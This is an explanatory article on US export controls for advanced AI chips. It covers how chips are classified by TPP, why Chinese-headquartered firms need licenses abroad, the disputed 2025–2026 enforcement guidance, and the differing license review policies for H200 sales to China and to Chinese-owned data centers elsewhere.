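# Offshore data centers owned by foreign firms and the presumption of denial in US chip export rules

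## How does the United States control exports of AI chips?

The United States requires sellers to get a government license before they ship advanced AI chips to certain countries or companies. China is the main target, and the restrictions also cover Chinese companies abroad, so a seller needs a license to supply a Beijing firm's data center whether it is in Malaysia or Beijing. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed applications to ship the Nvidia H200, a chip for training and running AI models, to users in China case by case. But when the buyer is a Chinese company and the data center is in a third country, they apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse the license unless there is a good reason to grant it. In November 2026, the government added a license requirement for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over a network, regardless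 of who owns the data centers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for AI chips. These rules belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS first put AI chips under special controls in October 2022. It extended the controls a year later, saying that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons, and that China seeks the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

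BIS can change the rules very quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of its authority, exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and collect comments before a rule takes effect. In January 2025, for example, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports to the whole world. In May 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. There is no longer a worldwide license requirement for AI chips, though older guides still describe one.

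### Which chips the rules cover

BIS gives each type of controlled product a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the servers and other assemblies that contain them under 4A090. (Some products that contain such chips already have a number for another reason, such as encryption. These get a ".z" at the end of that number, and the chip rules cover them too.)

Classification 3A090 sorts chips mainly by arithmetic speed. Its measure is total processing performance, or TPP, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

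TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which by industry convention counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. The result is the "teraflops" or "TOPS" figure on a chip's data sheet, and TPP is that figure times the number of bits in each input. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Chips can usually work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from making a chip look faster or slower by quoting a different precision. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

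Nvidia's advertised chip speeds often assume sparsity, which means the chip skips some of the zeros in suitably arranged matrices. BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing. Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 990 trillion without it. Multiplying 990 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, half of what the advertised speed would give.

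*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the TPP of the B300, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation, at 3.54 times that of the H200. That works out to about 56,000, equivalent to 14,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers.

Both chips are far above the main threshold. The top class, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their "performance density", TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Without the density rule, buyers could easily get around the limit on total speed by wiring many small, dense chips together. A lower class, 3A090.b, covers data center chips that are somewhat slower or less dense, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use.

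Manufacturers design chips to fall just below these thresholds. The 2022 version of the rule applied only to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which were close to its best products but had slower connections. BIS extended the rule to cover those chips in 2023. Nvidia's next chip for export, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the lower class begins for chips of modest density. The H20 figure is an estimate based on the 23.6-fold gap that Del Sozzo and colleagues found between it and the B300.

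TPP does not account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. This matters a great deal for AI because arithmetic units sit idle until their data arrives, and the problem is growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double. They point out that the thresholds on AI chips did not include memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since added it, at least for deciding which chips get the more lenient review for China. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), uses "total DRAM bandwidth", the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, at which data can move between the chip and all its working memory, whether that memory is in the same package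 or elsewhere on the board. The total excludes traffic already counted toward the chip's links to other devices.

### What counts as an export

In the simplest case, an export is a shipment from the United States to another country. The EAR also apply to what happens afterwards. If a company in Malaysia sends its Nvidia servers to Indonesia, that is a *reexport*. If it sells them to another company in Malaysia, or keeps them but puts them to a materially different use, that can be an *in-country transfer*. Either can require its own US license, even if no American takes part and the original sale was legal.

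Each of these terms applies when an item's location, holder or purpose changes. BIS has long treated sending hardware or software code abroad as an export, but it did not treat letting a foreigner use a distant computer as one, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

These controls are difficult to apply to AI chips because most of the chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips there, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a finished chip may go from Taiwan to a server factory and on to a customer without entering the United States. The EAR address this through *foreign direct product rules*, which put a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if it passes two tests. It must be the right kind of product, which broadly means one made with specified American technology, software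 or equipment, and it must be going to a place or party that the rule names.

There are more than a dozen such rules, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), each with its own scope. The advanced computing rule now covers destinations worldwide, so its second test excludes almost nothing. BIS kept that scope in November 2026 when it dropped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as a major development. Because advanced chip production almost everywhere depends on American design software and machinery, US rules apply to a leading AI chip wherever it goes.

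Even when a chip is "subject to the EAR," not every sale needs a license. For example, a company may be able to sell it to most buyers in Japan without one.

### When a seller needs a license

Whether a transaction needs a license is a separate question from how BIS will judge the application if it does. News reports that Washington has "allowed" or "banned" a chip often fail to distinguish the two. The January 2026 rule, for instance, changed only how BIS judges applications to send H200s to China and kept the license requirement in place.

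Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether an item needs an export license depends on where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it.

Some AI chip exports need a license because of the destination country alone, such as an H200 shipped to a local company in Thailand. The list of these countries starts with the EAR's country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, minus some close US partners that also appear in a more favored group. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sent there would be diverted elsewhere. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the seller reports the sales.

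Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It contains China (including Hong Kong for these purposes), Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, along with several poorer or war-torn states such as Afghanistan, Libya, Somalia and Sudan. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules add it by name and repeatedly refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

Whether an export needs a license depends partly on the end user. A sale to Huawei's office in Germany needs one, even though Germany is a close US ally, because Huawei is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and people it regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy. For advanced chips, BIS also requires a license for sales to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company is not on the list.

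A sale can require a license because of its end use. Suppose an engineering firm in the same German city, with no Chinese connection and no listing, orders servers, and the seller learns that they will run simulations for another country's missile program. The seller then needs a license. The remote access rule of November 2026 also depends on end use, and applies when chips are used in a data center that will supply a large volume of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

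A seller who finds no problem with the destination still has to check the customer and the purpose, because each can trigger controls separately. An exemption from one control does not exempt the sale from the others.

### What a seller has to know

Some of these controls apply regardless of what the seller believed. An exporter who misclassifies a chip, or ships to a company on the Entity List by mistake, has still broken the rules. End-use controls, however, depend on what the customer intends to do with the chip, so they generally apply only where the seller has "knowledge" of that purpose.

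The EAR's broad definition of "knowledge" keeps this from being a generous loophole. Since 1996, as Morgan Lewis explain, the definition has included "reason to know" and "an awareness of a high probability" as well as actual knowledge. For example, a new customer might order a thousand servers but refuse to say where its parent company is headquartered and be unable to show that the data center has enough electricity to run them. Guidance that BIS issued in May 2025 lists both problems as red flags. A seller who sees them and ships without making inquiries may well have "knowledge" of whatever an inquiry would have revealed. A signed promise from the customer is useful, but it does not cancel the red flags.

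BIS has begun to enforce the "reason to know" part of the definition. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to plead guilty and pay $140 million in penalties, in a settlement that Morgan Lewis describes as the first to rest on that part.

General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from buying, financing, transporting, storing, using or servicing an item if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. A data center operator that has never exported anything can therefore commit a violation by running chips that it knows, or has reason to know, another party obtained illegally.

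### How BIS judges an application

When a seller needs a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which is the position officials start from when they consider an application. Three review policies apply to AI chips.

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a *presumption of approval* for most applications to send advanced chips to places that required a license but were outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, such as the United Arab Emirates. Under this policy, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. The policy excluded buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

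*Case-by-case review* starts with no presumption for or against approval. BIS and the other reviewing agencies consider the chip, the buyer, the purpose and the safeguards, and may approve the application, deny it, or attach conditions. H200-class chips for users in China now qualify for this review if the exporter supplies a long set of certifications. An application without them returns to the strictest category.

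Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS refuses a license unless the applicant shows strong grounds for approval. This is still short of a ban. An exporter may not need to apply at all if the sale qualifies for a license exception, which is a standing permission in the EAR for transactions that meet set conditions. One of these, Notified Advanced Computing, can cover data center chips in the lower 3A090.b class, but not the H200. The exporter can also choose a weaker chip or a different recipient so that another policy applies, or apply anyway and argue that the sale is special. If BIS is not persuaded, it sends a notice of its intent to deny, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The applicant can appeal a final refusal within the Commerce Department.

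The January 2026 rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers abroad but doesn't say what an applicant must show to overcome it. Outsiders can't work out the standard from past decisions either, because the law requires BIS to keep information about individual applications confidential unless it finds that release would serve the national interest.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review, it predicted 100 more license applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. This evidence is indirect, but if BIS is right, much of the presumption's effect comes from sellers not applying because they expect to be denied.

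## Why does a Chinese company need a license outside China, and which companies count as Chinese?

BIS first controlled AI chips by destination. Its October 2022 rule required a license to send them to China or Macau. A Chinese company could generally buy the same chips without a license for a data center elsewhere, such as in Singapore, unless the company was on the Entity List.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route. Since November 17, 2023, a seller has needed a license to send advanced chips to a China-headquartered firm in any foreign country. A firm counts as China-headquartered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or Macau. BIS explained that Chinese companies could otherwise undermine the 2022 controls by "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their AI models there. It had in mind cloud providers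 with headquarters in China and data centers elsewhere.

This reasoning applies better to AI than to most controlled goods. Parts made on a machine tool in Penang have to be shipped, but a company that trains an AI model there can copy it to Shenzhen over the internet. The location of the chips therefore makes little difference if the worry is what a Chinese company can do with the model.

The 2023 control depended on who received the chips, so it did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips that a Malaysian company owned. BIS did not require a license for such rentals until November 2026.

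### How the 2023 rule followed companies abroad

BIS restricted chip sales to China-headquartered firms in two ways, depending on the destination country. Exports to some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, required a license because of the destination, so BIS only had to exclude China-headquartered firms from the presumption of approval it gave other buyers. Exports to other countries, such as Germany or Malaysia, did not, so BIS wrote a new control, § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, which required a license if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were going to a China-headquartered firm.

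BIS also needed jurisdiction over chips made outside the United States, so it extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing worldwide when the chips are for a China-headquartered firm. The rule applies if such a firm is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, end user, or a consignee that handles the goods on the way. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by having a local distributor place the order. Being only the buyer, with someone else running the data center, doesn't help much either.

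BIS left Chinese companies abroad an easier way to buy weaker chips. The license exception Notified Advanced Computing lets a seller ship certain chips after notifying BIS of the model, its speed, the quantity, the buyer and the expected use. BIS then has 25 days to demand a license application instead. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), a seller must give this notice for sales to China and to China-headquartered firms anywhere. Each notice can name only one end user, and a distributor can't be a party to it, which makes it harder to hide the real customer behind a middleman.

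The same rules apply to companies from the other countries in Country Group D:5, of which there were 21 by BIS's count in December 2023. Few of those countries have companies that buy AI chips in bulk, so in practice the arguments have been about China.

### How the requirement came into doubt

The 2023 control was in part 744 of the EAR, which contains the controls on end users and end uses. In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule merged it, for the most powerful chips, into a worldwide license requirement in § 742.6, where requirements depend mainly on the product and its destination. This seemed to be an administrative change, because a separate requirement for Chinese companies abroad would have been redundant once a license was required for every country.

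Then, on May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters had to work out whether BIS had also given up the older requirement, which for the most powerful chips, including Nvidia's best, now existed only in that rule. The requirement was much clearer for weaker data center chips, classified under 3A090.b, because the AI Diffusion Rule had left their control in § 744.23.

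Doubt about which companies counted as Chinese mattered most in countries like Malaysia and Singapore. A sale to the United Arab Emirates needed a license because of the destination, whoever owned the buyer. Before November 2026, the buyer's ownership was the only thing that could determine whether a sale to Malaysia needed a license.

A seller could cite BIS's own announcement to argue that the requirement had lapsed. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), reports that BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, would formalize the repeal, and would issue a replacement "in the future." Taken literally, that covers everything the rule had added to § 742.6, including the part about Chinese companies.

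There were also good arguments that Chinese companies abroad still needed a license. BIS later described its promise more narrowly, as covering only the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements", and the license requirement for these companies was more than a year old when that rule came out. The promise also didn't repeal § 742.6, which remained in the regulations throughout, so a company that shipped without a license was relying on BIS not to enforce it.

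In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that BIS's announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The announcement therefore could not formally take effect until BIS had sent it to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO, which BIS had not done. On a strict view, even the worldwide license requirement had never been suspended. Rosenbaum and Levitt think the decision probably had limited practical effect, because the GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything.

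### The guidance of May 2026

On May 31, 2026, 19 days after the GAO's decision, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips.

The license requirement for Chinese companies predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS's policy of not enforcing the worldwide requirement applies only to chips for other buyers. BIS was therefore enforcing the same paragraph of § 742.6 for sales to some buyers but not others. In the summer of 2026, a seller could send Blackwell chips to a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor without a license, but needed a license to send them to the Chinese-owned data center next door.

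A few weeks later, BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covers servers and other products in the ".z" classes. Otherwise, a company could have avoided the license requirement by buying the chips inside one of these products.

The license requirement may have lost its knowledge condition when it moved from § 744.23 to § 742.6. The 2023 version applied when the seller had "knowledge" of the buyer's Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS's 2026 description of the requirement does not mention knowledge. If the condition is gone, a seller could be in violation even if it checked carefully and the customer deceived it about who the parent company was, although BIS would presumably consider the check when setting a penalty.

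BIS also wrote that, "until further notice," the guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips they already have.

Operators needed this reassurance because General Prohibition 10 bans knowingly using illegally supplied items. Once BIS announced that sales to Chinese companies abroad had required a license all along, an operator with unlicensed chips in such a data center could hardly claim ignorance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads the sentence as a limited exception to that prohibition. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* also reads it as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license.

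BIS did not explain what makes an operator "bona fide". Baker McKenzie notes that the phrase could cover several kinds of business, which matters because often one company owns a data center building, another owns the servers, and a third runs them. The firm advises operators to reassess their obligations before they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services. An operator that keeps existing machines running has a stronger legal position than one that uses the same sentence to justify an expansion.

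BIS addressed this reassurance to operators and offered nothing similar to the companies that had sold or shipped the chips. It referred them to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, under which a company reports its own possible violations in the hope of a lighter penalty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* suggests that this referral may signal closer attention from BIS's enforcement staff.

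### Clarification or loophole?

BIS and its critics agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether to call the year before the guidance a period of confusion or a gap in the controls.

BIS says there was never a loophole. A spokesperson said the guidance was "clarifying export license requirements that have been in place since 2023" (Tolomia, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the law the same way but adds that "industry-wide confusion" may have led companies to violate it inadvertently. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, blames BIS's May 2025 announcement for the uncertainty about whether the older control was also suspended.

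The day after the guidance came out, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, criticized the administration for potentially letting advanced chips go to Chinese companies' overseas units and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Warren said the administration's failure to update its rules "may have inadvertently allowed" the chips to reach companies headquartered in China (Alper, 2026, *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump*). Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters also wrote that the Commerce Department had "created the opening" in May 2025. Nobody has published a firm count of the chips involved, though one supply-chain source estimated hundreds of thousands.

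Nvidia's experience gives each side some support. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it by letter that it needed a license for such sales. This is good evidence that BIS never meant to drop the requirement. It also suggests that BIS knew the public rules were unclear and told the largest supplier privately before it told everyone else. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, not the many others that build servers with Nvidia's chips or resell them. AMD, which makes competing chips, did not respond when Reuters asked about its position.

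BIS is probably right about the law, since it never repealed the requirement and its reading of its own announcement is at least natural. The critics' complaint still holds, because a license requirement works mainly by deterring companies from shipping, and for a year some companies could reasonably doubt that this one existed. BIS could have removed that doubt at any time by publishing the page of text it eventually released. The sentence about bona fide operators is also hard to explain unless BIS thought some chips had arrived without the required licenses.

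FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, objects to both the delay and the remedy. It notes that companies that bought chips without a license may keep using them, and that BIS announced no new enforcement measures, such as requiring chip makers to check that their orders are not ending up with Chinese subsidiaries.

Another complaint was that the non-enforcement announcement had disabled a second safeguard, which the guidance did not restore. After Huawei used a shell company to order chips from TSMC, BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip needs an export license unless they have made certain checks on the customer. But the rule contained no license requirement of its own. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren argued that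 it had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, so once BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a factory could again make chips for an unvetted intermediary in a third country without a license. She asked BIS for every letter it had sent to any company since May 2025 about whether such sales needed a license.

Concern about this was bipartisan. In *Moolenaar* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, thanked BIS for clarifying the rules on Chinese companies abroad and asked it to make clear that the foundry rule was also still in effect.

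In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated the headquarters requirement as existing law, which removed any remaining doubt about the requirement for Chinese companies. This helps sellers from now on, but it doesn't settle how BIS will treat earlier shipments to Chinese subsidiaries, such as one made in December 2025.

### What makes a company Chinese

A seller has to check where both the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. To find the ultimate parent, the seller traces ownership up from the customer to a company that no other company owns.

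The word "headquartered" covers companies that a test based on place of incorporation would miss. Alibaba, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou. Many other Chinese technology companies have a similar structure, which lets them sell shares to foreign investors.

BIS did not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent" in the May 2026 guidance or the June follow-up. This does no harm in ordinary cases, but in harder ones a seller may need to know whether a headquarters is the registered office, the place where senior executives work, or the place where most of the business happens. The seller may also need to know whether a "parent" must own more than half of a company or can control it in some other way. Law firms have responded by telling clients to investigate broadly. Crowell & Moring recommends tracing the "ultimate beneficial ownership" of every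 customer for advanced chips, which means finding the people or companies that ultimately own the customer, even through intermediaries.

**A wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia.** Suppose a Beijing company sets up a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur with a Malaysian board and staff and its own offices. The subsidiary arguably has its headquarters in Malaysia, but its ultimate parent is in Beijing, so a seller needs a license to supply it. Adding a Singaporean holding company in between does not change this, because the seller has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent. This was the typical case in the disputed year. Since November 2026, a seller has needed a license for most buyers in Malaysia anyway, but the Beijing parent still counts heavily against the application because it triggers the presumption of denial.

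Suppose a Japanese company owns 70 percent of a data center business in Osaka and a Chinese cloud company owns the other 30 percent. The business is headquartered in Japan, and in ordinary usage its parent is the Japanese company, so the test does not seem to apply. Exporting the chips to Japan does not in itself require a license.

The answer would be uncertain if the partners owned half each, or if the Chinese company had the right to appoint the managers despite its smaller stake. BIS's guidance gives no percentage and no indication of how much weight such rights carry. In the November 2026 rule, BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. They should find a 30 percent Chinese stake, but the requirement does not establish that the stake by itself makes the joint venture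 Chinese.

The intended user can matter as much as the shareholding. BIS's wording covers chips that are "for" a China-headquartered firm, so a seller who knows that the Osaka business will hand the servers to its Chinese partner can't rely on the business's majority-Japanese ownership. If the partner will only use the servers over a network, the remote access rule may apply instead. A seller who is unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

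**A company that has moved from China to Singapore.** The test concerns where a company has its headquarters now. It does not mention where the company was founded, the nationality of its founders, or where it first raised money. If a startup from Shanghai has really moved its management to Singapore, and no Chinese company stands above it, then on the plain wording it is a Singaporean company. (Since November 2026 a seller has needed a license to supply it there anyway, as in Malaysia.)

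It may be difficult to establish whether a company has really moved its headquarters out of China. The chief executive might live in Singapore while most of the engineers, and the executives who direct them, remain in Shanghai. A new registered address would be poor evidence in that case, and a cautious seller would treat the company as Chinese, or at least ask more questions. Moving also achieves nothing if the old Shanghai company still owns the new Singaporean one. A company that wants to fall outside the test has a better chance if it sets up a new parent company in Singapore that owns the Shanghai business. A definition of "headquartered" would settle how much of the management would have to move for BIS to accept the result.

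If a company headquartered in Beijing builds a data center in Virginia, a seller needs no export license to supply it with H200s, because nothing leaves the United States and so there is no export. In its 2023 FAQs, BIS confirmed that its worldwide controls don't cover shipments into the United States, so they don't apply to servers that arrive from a factory in Taiwan. If the company later moves the servers to a data center in Mexico, that is an export and needs a license.

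BIS's stated reason for following Chinese companies abroad seems to apply in Virginia too, since a model trained there can be sent to Beijing just as quickly. The rules treat the two places differently because of the limits of export law. With proper legal grounds, American authorities can still use other powers to inspect a data center in Virginia or seize its equipment, which they can't readily do in Johor.

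### The 50 percent test for listed companies

BIS set a specific ownership threshold in another rule, the Affiliates Rule, which it published in September 2025. Under that rule, as BIS (2025) described it, any company at least 50 percent owned by Entity List companies, directly or indirectly, automatically came under the same restrictions as its owners. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on certain sanctions lists and on the Military End User List, which names companies with ties to foreign armed forces, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that BIS modeled the rule on one the Treasury Department has long used for economic sanctions.

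The stakes of several listed owners can add up to the 50 percent. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a business and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the rule applies. If the owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the business.

Restrictions can also pass down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B. The listed company indirectly owns only a quarter of B. But A is restricted because of its owner, and A's 50 percent stake in B is enough to restrict B too.

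The Affiliates Rule and the chip rules' ultimate-parent test use different criteria. The Affiliates Rule depends on whether a company's owners are listed, wherever they are, and applies to all the goods that the listing restricts. The ultimate-parent test applies to advanced chips and depends on where the top company has its headquarters, whether or not it is listed. A wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary of an unlisted Beijing company therefore falls under the ultimate-parent test but not the Affiliates Rule.

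A seller can apply a fixed-percentage test by checking a shareholder register, but a company that wants to stay outside the rule might sell enough shares to bring its listed owners' stake down to 49 percent. The ultimate-parent test has no threshold for companies to stay under, although sellers have to judge borderline cases themselves and risk a penalty for getting one wrong.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10, 2025, only six weeks after issuing it. The suspension was part of a trade deal with China but applied to companies from every country. It was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which took effect that day, keeps the rule on hold for another two months, through January 10, 2027. China's commerce ministry also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities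 by two months, and attributed the extension to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Whether the Affiliates Rule returns in January therefore seems to depend more on those talks than on views about how ownership tests should work.

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS has gone back to its older standard, under which a subsidiary that is "legally distinct" from a listed parent generally does not share the parent's restrictions, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains. An unlisted German subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can therefore buy many ordinary American products that its parent can't.

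The suspension matters less for advanced chips, because that same subsidiary has its ultimate parent in China and needs a license anyway. It matters more for a business with several listed Chinese shareholders and no parent. If two of them own 30 percent each and a German company owns the remaining 40 percent, the Affiliates Rule would restrict the business. With the rule suspended, a seller must use the ultimate-parent test, which may not identify any of the three as the parent.

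## Why can a chip be licensed for a data center in China but refused to a Chinese-owned one abroad?

BIS presumes denial for Nvidia's most powerful chips whether a Chinese company wants them in Shanghai or in Malaysia. Since January 15, 2026, however, it has reviewed applications to send the H200 to Shanghai case by case, while still presuming denial if a Chinese company wants the same chip in Malaysia. BIS did not explain the difference in the rule that created it, and no official seems to have explained it since.

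On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS put this into effect about five weeks later with the January 2026 rule.

### What the January 2026 rule changed

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900, so BIS probably chose that limit with the chip in mind. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, which is far over the limit.

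BIS also says in its summary of the rule that the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), interprets this as excluding chips designed solely for export, the kind Nvidia had sold to China since 2022.

The rule also requires that the exporter ship the chips from the United States and that the end user be located in China or Macau. The end user's nationality doesn't matter for the second condition, so a German carmaker's data center in Shanghai meets it. A Shanghai carmaker's data center in Germany doesn't qualify because it is outside China and Macau.

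Under § 742.6(b)(10)(iii) of the EAR, BIS presumes denial for "all other applications" of two kinds. One kind covers chips going to or within a D:5 country or Macau. The other covers chips going anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered in one of those places, or whose ultimate parent is, so it includes a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia or Germany.

The requirement to ship from the United States matters because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. If Nvidia sent the chips straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would treat the shipment like a reexport and presume denial. As Pillsbury points out, an exporter has to bring foreign-made chips into the United States before it can use the new policy.

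BIS also dealt with overlaps between review policies. In mid-2026, the paragraph after the one on China still gave exports to a group of close US allies a presumption of approval, so a Chinese company's data center in Japan would have fitted both paragraphs. BIS had added a sentence under which "this licensing policy" applies if an application meets the criteria of more than one policy. The natural reading is that the paragraph on China takes precedence, so a Chinese company gains nothing by putting its data center in an allied country.

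One sentence in BIS's explanation of the rule is broader than the regulation. It describes a presumption of denial for exports to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, "including" those located elsewhere. Taken literally, that would cover even a Chinese company in Shanghai, and the new policy of case-by-case review would apply to almost nobody. Under the regulation, the presumption applies only to applications that do not qualify for case-by-case review.

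The remote access rule of November 2026 seems to have left these licensing policies unchanged. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a change to how officials judge H200 applications. BIS may have made minor edits to the regulatory paragraph, since parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were next to it, but it announced no new policy for data centers owned by Chinese companies.

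### The conditions for case-by-case review

An exporter can submit the required certification with its application or commit to submitting it before the chips leave.

Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay US customers' existing or new orders for any of its advanced chips, not just the model it wants to export. It must also show that the sales will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States. Pillsbury reports that the day before the rule took effect, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China warned the Commerce Department that a worldwide memory shortage could make these requirements hard to meet.

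There is also a cap on volume:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to customers in the United States

Both totals cover the same model and run from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Since every chip of one model has the same TPP, the cap allows one chip to be exported to China for every two sold in the United States. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s to American customers, it could export one million to China. China would then get a third of the combined total, so Morgan Lewis understates the US share when it describes the cap as keeping at least half of the supply for the US market. A chip that Nvidia designed only for Chinese buyers would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero.

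Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the exporter's description. It checks their speed, memory bandwidth and connections to other chips, and can test a sample it chooses from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

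Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes and that no company on the Entity List will have remote access to them. It must also describe the site's physical security and the recipient's procedures for checking its own customers. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. That list could easily include most of a Chinese cloud company's customers.

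If a recipient rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained on them to a user the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. Many Chinese AI developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, this condition would bar a developer from publishing a model it trained on rented H200s.

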